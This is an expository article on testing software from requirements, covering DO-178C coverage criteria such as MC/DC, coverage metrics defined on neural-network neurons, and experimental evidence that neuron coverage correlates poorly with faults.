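# Generating tests from requirements for machine-learning systems, and the limits of structural coverage

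## How critical software is tested, and what changes with a neural network

In requirements-based testing, engineers derive a program's tests from a written statement of what the program must do. This is the standard way to test software whose failure could kill people, such as the programs that help fly an airliner. The aviation industry also measures how much of the program's code the tests ran. Engineers now want to put neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, into aircraft and cars. For a neural network, measuring how much code the tests ran gives almost no information, so engineers have to rely on the requirements and the tests they can derive from them.

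A test is an input, or a sequence of inputs, together with a way of deciding whether the system under test responded correctly. This way of deciding is called the oracle, and it may be a stored expected value, a second program or a person who looks at the result. A test suite is a collection of tests. A requirement is a checkable statement of intended behaviour, and it usually has a precondition (the situation in which it applies) and a postcondition (what the system must then do).

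Testers cannot run every possible input, so they also need a rule for when to stop. An adequacy criterion provides that rule by listing what the test suite should exercise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the resulting score as the percentage of the listed test objectives that the suite covers. The list comes from the requirements in requirements coverage and from the program's internal structure in structural coverage.

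### Three ways to cover a decision

Suppose a controller contains the line "if A and (B or C), apply the brakes", where the conditions A, B and C are each true or false.

Statement coverage requires the test suite to execute every statement at least once. A single test with A and B true and C false is enough here, because it turns the brakes on and leaves no statement unexecuted. That test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites the software-testing author Glenford Myers's view that this criterion is "generally considered useless".

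Decision coverage, which many programmers know as branch coverage, requires the whole decision to be true at least once and false at least once. Adding a test with A false, B true and C false achieves that. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten B and C and written "if A".

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds the demand that each condition affect the outcome independently. In its strictest form, the tester must produce for each condition two tests that differ in that condition alone and lead to different outcomes. Four tests do this for the braking decision:

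| Test | A | B | C | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate A, tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. A decision with *n* inputs needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for trying every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units from the mid-1990s, and two of those expressions had 36 conditions or more. For 36 inputs, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

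Running fewer tests means that some errors can be missed. All four tests in the table would still pass if the programmer had written an exclusive "or" (B or C but not both), because the two versions give different results only when all three conditions are true. According to Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the committee behind the aviation standard adopted MC/DC as a compromise. It wanted tests to explore the logic of the most critical software fully but knew that exhaustive truth tables were impractical, so it chose an approach that three aircraft programmes had adapted from the testing of hardware logic.

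### The division of labour in DO-178C

That standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software needs MC/DC, level B needs decision coverage, and level C needs statement coverage. Level D needs no structural coverage, but its tests must still cover the high-level requirements.

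The order of work matters more than the coverage percentages. Engineers first write tests from the requirements and review whether every requirement has adequate tests. They measure which parts of the code those tests executed only after that review. Holloway insists that structural coverage analysis is not a form of testing, and explains the reasoning that the standard leaves implicit. A separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements, so software that meets them is safe enough. The tests provide evidence that the software meets its requirements, and engineers use the coverage measurement to look for gaps in that evidence.

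Tests written from requirements can leave gaps in structural coverage because one requirement can lead to quite different code. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors a stop light. One programmer sets "red on" directly from the red lamp's signal. Another sets it whenever neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. Someone writing tests from the requirement has no reason to know which version exists. A suite with one red case and one green case fully exercises the first version, but it doesn't show that the yellow signal has any effect in the second.

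The standard lists several possible causes when the measurement finds code that no test exercised. The tests or the requirements may be incomplete. The code may also be dead, meaning that no requirement calls for it, or deactivated, meaning that the designers deliberately switched it off in this configuration. The engineer must write any missing test from the requirements and not from the code, because a tester who gets the expected result by reading the program will tend to confirm its mistakes.

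The tutorial gives an example of an error the second check can catch. The requirement calls for A and (B xor C), where "xor" is the exclusive "or", but the programmer has typed B and (B xor C) by mistake. Four tests written from the requirement all pass, because the wrong formula gives the right answer on each of them. The tests would achieve MC/DC on the correct code but not on the code as written, because whenever B is false the outer "and" yields false regardless of the result of the "xor". The analyst sees that the "xor" lacks a test, goes back to the requirement to write one, and finds that the code has B where it should have A.

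The check can also fail when a program lacks a required function. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) point out in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* that a weak test suite can still reach full structural coverage in this case, because the missing code has no lines to leave unexecuted.

### What a neural network computes

In a neural network, numbers do the work that hand-written rules do in an ordinary program. A feedforward network, the simplest kind, consists of layers of small computing units, the neurons, and passes values from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and adds one more number, its bias:

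u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In a classification network, the output neuron with the largest sum determines the label.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) works through a network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, three neurons in its first hidden layer, and zero biases. The weights from the first input to the three neurons are 4, 0 and −1, and those from the second input are 1, −2 and 1. For the input (0, 1), the neurons compute the sums 1, −2 and 1, and the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 1. The next layer does the same with its own weights, computing 3, −2 and 8 and passing on 3, 0 and 8.

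A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error on a collection of examples, the training data. The developers choose the number and arrangement of neurons, the data and how the training is run. The resulting rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post consists of thousands or millions of numbers.

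### Why one input covers the code

The program that runs a finished network is short. In outline it looks like this:

```
v = input
for each hidden layer k:
    v = max(0, W[k]·v + b[k])
u = W[out]·v + b[out]
return the position of the largest value in u
```

Every input passes through every line, and the program reads the weights as data from the arrays `W` and `b`. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) note in *TensorFuzz* that real implementations may contain many branches, but that many of these depend on matrix sizes. The network's architecture fixes those sizes, so different inputs often execute the same lines and branches but produce quite different results.

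Coverage is still easy to achieve if the ReLU is written as an explicit branch ("if the sum is negative, return zero"). In the example above, the single input (0, 1) exercised both outcomes of the branch because the sums in the first hidden layer were 1 and −2. That completes decision coverage of the line, and also MC/DC, since the decision contains only one condition. A layer with hundreds of neurons normally has both positive and negative sums, so one input is usually enough there too.

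Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) examined fifteen networks in *DeepXplore* that recognised handwritten digits, classified photographs, steered cars or detected malware. One randomly chosen input executed all the code in most of the networks, and ten inputs did so in every network.

Code coverage therefore cannot distinguish a good network from a useless one. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the same lines would run and coverage would stay at 100 per cent. For another purpose, Pei and colleagues trained two digit recognisers of the same design, one on correct data and the other on data in which 30 per cent of the nines were labelled "1". The second network's fault was subtler than random weights, but it too lay entirely in the weights, so statement coverage could not detect it.

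Tests that run all the code can still miss a programming error if only unusual values trigger it. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately used a badly implemented error function in a digit classifier with 98 per cent accuracy. None of the images in the dataset caused a numerical failure, but their tool, which makes random changes to inputs, quickly found images that did.

If the analysis treats each neuron's ReLU as a separate decision, rather than counting one shared line of code, full coverage under criteria such as MC/DC becomes intractable, according to Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. They judge full coverage trivial for networks that use tanh, a smooth activation function without a branch. They also consider such coverage less meaningful for neural networks than for ordinary code. A condition in ordinary code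 describes a situation that a programmer had in mind, whereas nobody can prescribe what an individual neuron stands for.

Full structural coverage is easy to reach with a neural network, but the bigger problem for DO-178C is that the coverage means little. When tests leave a line of ordinary code unexecuted, an analyst can look for the requirement behind it and may find that none exists. A weight cannot be traced this way. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions they serve. They conclude that a network can meet the standard's structural coverage objectives even though the result does not represent its behaviour. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a level C network, excludes statement coverage for the same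 reason, although the standard lists it for that level. Statement coverage can still expose an untested routine in the surrounding software, but it cannot reveal unintended behaviour in the learned component. Since 2017, researchers have responded with criteria that count neurons instead of statements, and standards committees have begun to write separate guidance for learned components.

### Requirements as formulas

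Requirements coverage does not depend on how a system works inside, so in principle it applies unchanged to a neural network. Its weakness is that requirements written in English are often ambiguous. Linear temporal logic (LTL) removes this ambiguity. It describes sequences of states, and in each state every basic statement, such as "the autopilot is on", is either true or false. LTL adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). G means always, F means eventually (now or later), X means in the next state, and U means until. The formula "p U q" is true if q is true at some point and p is true in every state before it.

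Whalen and colleagues take an example from a flight guidance system. If the flight director, a cockpit display of steering cues, is off, it must come on when the autopilot engages. With shortened names their formula is:

G((not display and not autopilot) → X(autopilot → display))

The formula means that whenever the display and the autopilot are both off, then at the next moment the display must be on if the autopilot is. A run in which the autopilot never comes on also satisfies the formula, but it does not really test the requirement.

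A second example comes from an experimental NASA rover in Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*. While it is following a path, the rover must keep going and reach a traffic cone. The core of this requirement is:

G(on_path → F cone)

One requirement for a rover is that whenever it is on the path, it reaches the cone then or later. Mavridou and colleagues evaluated such a requirement on camera images using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They counted a statement as true when the score exceeded 0.4.

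LTL originally described runs that never end, but every test ends. The finite version, LTLf, evaluates formulas on finite runs. G means that its formula holds at every position up to the last, and F means that its formula holds at one of the remaining positions. Suppose a run has three states, with the display and the autopilot both off in the first two and both on in the third. The first formula holds. If the display were still off in the third state, the formula would fail at the second position, because both were off there and the next state broke the rule.

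If the original run stops after its second state, where both devices are off, the formula refers to a next state that does not exist. Whalen and colleagues follow earlier work and use two versions of the operator. In the last state, the weak version, X, counts as true and the strong version, X!, counts as false, so the shortened run passes with X and fails with X!. "Eventually" raises a similar difficulty. Under the ordinary finite reading, a rover still driving towards the cone when the recording stops has violated the second formula, even if it would have arrived a minute later. A weaker reading lets the run pass because it could be the beginning of a successful one. Whoever writes the oracle has to choose between the two readings and let the test run long enough for the choice to be fair.

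## Coverage criteria defined on neurons

Different inputs to a neural network mostly run the same code but produce different neuron values. Since 2017, researchers have defined coverage criteria on those values, treating neurons or ranges of their output much as older criteria treat statements and branches.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed the first of these criteria, neuron coverage, as part of a testing tool called DeepXplore. The tester picks a threshold t and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds t on at least one test input. For a network with the set of neurons N and a test suite T:

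NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

The vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set. The threshold can be zero, but in one experiment the researchers rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.75.

Pei and colleagues justified the criterion by comparing neurons to program statements, since both transform earlier outputs and pass on the results. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so it resembles a statement that did not run. They also relied on research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. They imagined a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary photographs rarely activate both, so a tester might never discover that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. The example shows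 why unusual combinations of features matter, but neuron coverage does not measure combinations. A picture of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without testing how the network classifies the clown.

Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code in the networks but never covered more than 34 per cent of the neurons. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. The researchers concluded that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned rules a test suite exercises. The room it leaves for further testing varies widely. The 10,000 standard test images covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three digit recognisers,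 while the ordinary test set for a detector of malicious PDF files covered all of the detector's neurons.

### A fully covered network with a fault

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what full neuron coverage can miss. Its input is a single number x, and it should answer "yes" when x is above 0.6 and "no" when x is below. Training has produced these neurons instead:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
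h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)

The network answers "yes" when h₁ > h₂, which happens whenever x is above 0.5.

A tester tries the inputs 0 and 1. For 0, the neurons output 0 and 0.5, and the network correctly answers "no". For 1, they output 0.5 and 0, and it correctly answers "yes". Each neuron has been active once, so neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100 per cent. Yet the network gives the wrong answer for every x between 0.5 and 0.6. The fault is in the value of x at which activity switches from one neuron to the other, and neuron coverage measures only whether each neuron was active at some point.

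### Ranges and rankings

A natural response is to look at how strongly each neuron responds. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first ran the training data through a network and recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. They expected faults both inside this range, which they called the major function region, and outside it, in the corner-case region. They defined several criteria accordingly:

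- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the number of sections that the tests reach, added up over all neurons, divided by k × |N|.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** is |U| / |N|, where U is the set of neurons whose output exceeds highₙ on at least one test.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** is (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|), where L is the set of neurons whose output falls below lowₙ on at least one test.
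- **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. A companion measure counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across the layers.

Ma and colleagues gave special attention to very active neurons because studies of how networks work had suggested that such neurons carry useful patterns.

Suppose the training inputs of the two-neuron network ran from 0 to 1, so that both neurons range from 0 to 0.5. With five sections per neuron, the inputs 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 1 reach every section, and all eight tests pass. The faulty inputs put h₁ in its lowest section, which the input 0 has already covered. With ten sections, full coverage would require an input between 0.55 and 0.6, which would expose the fault. But if the right threshold were 0.51, guaranteeing this would take a hundred sections, and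 the tester does not know in advance how many are needed. The other criteria can also be met without exposing the fault. The inputs −0.2 and 1.2 push each neuron above its training range and give full strong-activation coverage, while 0 and 1 give full top-1 coverage, but the network answers correctly on all four.

Finer sections also need more tests. One input reaches at most one section of each neuron, so 5,000 images can cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. Ma and colleagues used these numbers on two large image classifiers and covered 13.5 and 22.8 per cent of the sections. For boundary coverage, they suggest on the website that accompanies *DeepGauge* that the lower boundary is hard to cover because ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. If a ReLU neuron has already output zero in training, no input can take it lower, so boundary coverage in the two-neuron network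 cannot exceed 50 per cent.

To show that their criteria relate to faults, Ma and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered enough to change the network's answer but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. When they added 10,000 such images to the 10,000 standard test images for a digit recogniser, coverage of 10,000 sections per neuron rose from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent, and boundary coverage from 9.1 to 16.2 per cent. They inferred that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of finding defects. However, some of the rise may come from the suite's size alone, because adding tests can never lower these scores and the researchers compared the doubled suite with the original one, not with 20,000 ordinary images.

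### Sign-sign coverage

Sun and colleagues objected that such criteria ignore how the neurons in one layer affect those in the next. They took MC/DC, which requires each condition in a decision to affect the outcome independently, and treated a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum is zero or more and negative otherwise. Two test inputs cover a pair consisting of neuron i and neuron j in the next layer if:

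- neuron i changes sign between the two inputs,
- every other neuron in the same layer as i keeps its sign, and
- neuron j changes sign.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of all such pairs that the test suite covers.

In Sun and colleagues' small example network, the input (0.1, 0) produces sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 in the first hidden layer, and the input (0, −1) produces −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron's sum changes sign. In the next layer, the first neuron's sum also changes sign, from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover this pair of neurons.

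The strict form of MC/DC keeps the values of the other conditions fixed, but sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other neurons, so a covered pair does not prove that one neuron affected the other. In the calculation above, the second neuron in the first hidden layer kept its sign, but its output rose from 0 to 2. Multiplied by its weight of −7, that increase accounts for the whole of the −14 in the next layer. If only the first neuron had switched off, the sum in the next layer would have been 0 and its sign would not have changed.

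Sun and colleagues added three variants in which a large change of value replaces the change of sign in neuron i, in neuron j or in both. The tester decides what counts as large. In their experiments on digit recognisers, for example, the sum of neuron j had to at least double in one variant and grow fivefold in another.

### How a criterion steers test generation

A tool can use a coverage criterion to generate new tests as well as to score existing ones. It picks a neuron or pair of neurons that no test has covered and searches for an input that covers it. This search is easier in neural networks than in most programs because the tool can compute the gradient of a neuron's output, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that output.

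DeepXplore starts with several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled image that they all assign to the same class c. It picks one network j and one inactive neuron n at random, then changes the image step by step to increase this quantity:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x)[c] is the confidence of network i that image x belongs to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third activates the neuron. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. At each step the tool changes the image slightly along the gradient, within limits that keep it realistic, such as allowing only a uniform change of brightness. It stops when the networks disagree. The disagreement serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new image, but the tool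 misses any mistake that all the networks share. In one case, a slightly darker picture of a road made a steering network turn right into a guardrail instead of left.

Pei and colleagues included the neuron term because they wanted to find varied faults rather than repeats of the same one. They ran the tool three times on 2,000 images of digits, with and without the term. The term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, in the first run from 871 to 776. The altered images also differed more from their starting images, which the researchers took as a sign of greater diversity. This evidence is indirect, because an image can change a lot and still expose the same fault. Later tools also used coverage as a guide. *RobOT* (2021) describes two that aim to raise coverage under the criteria of Ma and colleagues. DeepHunter repeatedly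 alters randomly chosen starting inputs, and ADAPT switches between several strategies.

Sign-sign coverage needs a more exact search, because all but one of the neurons in a layer must keep their signs. Sun and colleagues use the fact that fixing which neurons pass on their sums and which output zero makes a ReLU network a linear function. They take this pattern from an existing input, change the signs that the test requires, and write the pattern as inequalities and the neurons' sums as equations. A linear-programming solver then finds the input closest to the original that satisfies them all, if one exists.

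The researchers wanted close inputs because two nearly identical images with different labels reveal a fault. In ten digit recognisers, between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs generated for sign-sign coverage were adversarial examples. This is good evidence for the generator but weaker evidence for the criterion, because searching for the closest input favours adversarial examples whatever the criterion. Sun, Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that the method does not work for very large networks or for smooth activation functions such as tanh. For those they use a gradient search, which moves the second input towards the first when the wrong neurons change sign and away from it otherwise.

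### Surprise coverage and NLC

Other criteria use the outputs of many neurons together. Surprise adequacy measures how far the neuron outputs for a new input lie from those for the training data. One version estimates how likely the new outputs are, another compares distances to training examples, and a third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the neuron outputs. Each gives a number with no upper limit, so a surprise value of 40 indicates that an input is unusual but not what share of the possible surprise values a test suite has covered.

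Surprise coverage turns surprise adequacy into a coverage criterion by dividing the interval between a lower and an upper bound into buckets and measuring the share of buckets that at least one test reaches. With bounds of 0 and 10 and five buckets, tests with surprise values of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach two buckets, or 40 per cent. A test with a value of 40 adds nothing because it lies beyond the upper bound. The tester must choose that bound and the number of buckets, and Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that the two are hard to tune separately.

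Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion without such settings. They argued that neurons, unlike program statements, are not independent units, because the neurons in a layer process an input jointly and one below the threshold can still affect the result. They drew up eight requirements for a good criterion. It should capture the continuous outputs of neurons, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs and the density of that distribution. The other four requirements are practical: the criterion should be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation when new tests arrive and have no parameters to tune.

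Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which they presented at a conference in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread. For a layer l with m neurons:

NLCₗ = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared deviation. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a more diverse test suite.

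### Which criteria imply which, and what they cost

One criterion implies another if every test suite that reaches 100 per cent on the first also reaches 100 per cent on the second. Sun and colleagues proved that sign-sign coverage implies neuron coverage. Both neurons in a covered pair change sign, so each is active on one of the two inputs. They also showed that a stricter criterion implies sign-sign coverage. This criterion requires a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons that the network can produce. The number of combinations can double with each additional neuron, so nobody can test them all in a network of realistic size.

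The table shows what the definitions imply for several other cases. It assumes ReLU neurons that were all active at some point in training, a threshold of zero and at least two sections per neuron.

| Criterion | Full coverage implies full | Work for each new test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | none of the others | one comparison per neuron |
| k-multisection | neuron coverage | find one section per neuron |
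| Strong activation | neuron coverage | one comparison per neuron |
| Boundary | strong activation and neuron coverage | two comparisons per neuron |
| Top-k | top-k coverage for any larger k | rank the neurons in each layer |
| Sign-sign | neuron coverage | compare neuron pairs with earlier tests |
| Surprise (likelihood or distance) | none of the others | compare with all the training data |
| NLC | has no full coverage | update a covariance matrix per layer |

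Multisection and strong-activation coverage do not imply each other, because one concerns outputs inside the training range and the other outputs above it.

The criteria differ greatly in how long they take to compute. One of the networks in Sun and colleagues' experiments has only 152 hidden neurons but 2,860 neuron pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. A call to their solver took between half a second and a second in networks of similar size. To save time, they also tried testing only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, with similar results. Yuan and colleagues excluded sign-sign coverage from their experiments because they found it infeasible for modern networks. In their experiments, distance-based surprise coverage took more than 12 hours for a single test suite on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, whereas criteria that are quick to update took a few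 minutes. Many tools computed coverage in slow loops and spent over 80 per cent of their testing time on it. Rewriting the loops as matrix operations made the calculation more than a hundred times faster.

### Why NLC breaks the rules of coverage

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks properties that any coverage criterion should have. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy, so they were also defending a rival approach, but their formal argument is easy to check.

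Coverage should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score. The variance of a neuron's outputs does not meet this requirement. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did.

The same thing happens in the two-neuron network. With the inputs 0 and 1, the NLC of the hidden layer is 0.0625. Adding the input 0.55, which exposes the fault, lowers it to about 0.042.

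Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall and proposed updating the score only when it rises. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool ignores 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets twenty times and found that the lowest score was up to 4.2 per cent below the highest on a set of small images and up to 10.4 per cent below it on ImageNet.

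NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Surprise adequacy had the same problem until its inventors added bounds and buckets. Once a test reaches a bucket or activates a neuron, it stays covered whatever tests follow, and the order of the tests makes no difference. Yuan and colleagues anticipated the objection to NLC, arguing that coverage of networks is not directly comparable to coverage of programs and that developers should just maximise NLC. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may help to guide a test generator, but a generator that follows the update rule would ignore the input 0.55 in the example above if it already had 0 and 1.

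The score has two further problems. Because it sums absolute covariances, it can be the same for layers whose neurons are correlated in quite different ways. Because it also sums across layers, one layer can dominate, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the outputs occupy, but concede that this would not fix the more basic faults. They suspect that a continuous criterion could be both monotonic and independent of order, though it might take a lot of computation and be hard to express as a percentage.

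### No requirement behind a neuron

Even a criterion with all these formal properties would not link coverage to requirements. An analyst can look for the requirement that an unexecuted statement implements, but no requirement corresponds to a particular section of a neuron's output range. Some neurons do respond to something recognisable, although Pei and colleagues caution that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular task. But a requirement to brake for pedestrians does not specify how strongly a face-detecting neuron should respond, or whether the network should contain one. If a section of the range is uncovered, the tester cannot tell whether a test is missing, whether no realistic input produces those values, or whether the section is unimportant.

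By contrast, the requirement for the two-neuron network includes the value 0.6. A tester who reads it would try an input just below that value, such as 0.59, and the network would wrongly output "yes".

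## What experiments show about neuron coverage and faults

Testers may raise a network's neuron coverage to expose more faults, to make the network harder to fool, or to get a more varied set of tests. Researchers have studied each of these goals separately since 2019. For image networks, there is strong evidence that raising coverage does not help expose more faults. There is less evidence on whether it makes networks harder to fool. Whether coverage measures variety depends on the coverage criterion and on how variety is defined.

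### How soon the score fills up

Neuron coverage often reaches 100 per cent, and it cannot rank test suites that have all reached that score. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of standard test sets in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. With a threshold of zero, the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set activated every neuron of LeNet-1, a small digit recogniser. The 10,000 small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, which span ten classes, also activated every neuron of a deeper network, ResNet-20, although it labelled only 68.7 per cent of them correctly. Adding more images to either set would not change its score, even if the network mislabelled them.

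A higher threshold leaves room for coverage to increase, but the same test suite can then look complete or badly deficient depending on the threshold the tester chooses. ResNet-20's coverage was still 99.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 but fell to 14 per cent at 0.75. LeNet-1's had already dropped to 31 per cent at 0.5. Boundary coverage has the opposite problem, as the standard test sets reached only 0.6 to 5.6 per cent of it on the four image classifiers. Usman and colleagues took this as a sign that the test images closely resemble the training images.

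### Suites with more failing inputs

When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to an ordinary test set, coverage rose, but the suite also doubled in size. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, separated the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of suite size. Their initial 5,000 CIFAR-10 images achieved 58.5 per cent k-multisection coverage of a ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

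Chen and colleagues then held the size of the test suites fixed. Their nine pairs of network and dataset included image classifiers of several sizes, two networks that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words. For each pair and each method of altering inputs, they assembled 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarially altered inputs in random proportions. If coverage tracks faults, suites with more altered inputs should have higher coverage. They tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They called any value below 0.4 weak. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

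| Criterion | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Settings at 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 of 29 |
| Top-k | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 of 29 |
| k-multisection | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 of 29 |
| Boundary | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 of 29 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 of 29 |
| Surprise (distance) | −0.74 | 0.78 | 5 of 25 |

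Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons or sections of their range, but its correlation could change sign within a single network. For the steering network Dave, it was 0.53 when the researchers blocked out parts of the camera image and −0.65 when they changed the lighting, meaning that suites with more altered images covered less. A tester who does not know what kind of fault to expect therefore cannot tell whether a higher score indicates a better test suite.

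Chen and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that altered inputs mostly produce neuron outputs in the same regions as ordinary inputs. The fast gradient sign method was an exception. This attack does not try to keep the altered image as close as possible to the original, and its images more easily push neurons outside their training range. For ResNet-20, the correlation of strong activation coverage was 0.72 with this attack but between 0.06 and 0.14 with three attacks that minimise the change. The criterion seems to have responded more to distance from ordinary data than to errors. Early evaluations that relied on this attack alone would have made the criterion look better than it was.

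Because sign-sign coverage is slow to compute, Chen and colleagues tested it in only one setting, using the VGG-16 network, CIFAR-10 images and a single attack. Across 200 suites of 1,000 images each, the correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54. One setting cannot establish how the criterion behaves elsewhere, but the result adds to the doubt about whether it helped Sun and colleagues' generator find adversarial examples.

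The likelihood version of surprise coverage, which compares neuron outputs with those for the training data, reached at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine pairs. It did very well on handwritten digits and steering, and poorly on the harder image collections, where the networks were less accurate. It also depended heavily on its upper bound, which Chen and colleagues set at the highest surprise value in the test data for the main experiment. When they lowered the bound to exclude the top tenth of values, the correlation for ResNet-20 under the fast gradient sign method fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

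They also assembled suites from ordinary inputs alone and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. About three-quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant, and none reached 0.4. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random draws from one test set all contain nearly the same share of errors, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict.

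### From failures to faults

Twenty misclassified images may all share one cause, so a test suite that finds them may have found only one fault. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore tried to count causes. They collected every image that a network misclassified in the training and test data, and used a separate pretrained network to describe each image by 512 features. They added the correct and incorrect labels, reduced the number of dimensions, and clustered similar failures, counting each cluster as one fault. A digit recogniser with 9,270 misclassified images had 85 faults by this count.

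To check the method, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus most of the images in one group. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified about two-thirds of the group's remaining images, but fewer than a third of the images in other groups. The groups overlap but seem to reflect partly separate weaknesses.

The researchers drew 60 suites of ordinary test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and correlated each suite's coverage with the number of faults it exposed. For a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.22 with 100 images and 0.22 with 400, neither significant. For LeNet-1, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with 100 images and 0.32 with 200, both significant. With only 60 suites at each size, the experiment could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2. But a criterion whose correlation with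 faults changes from negative to positive between 100 and 200 images doesn't help testers choose between suites.

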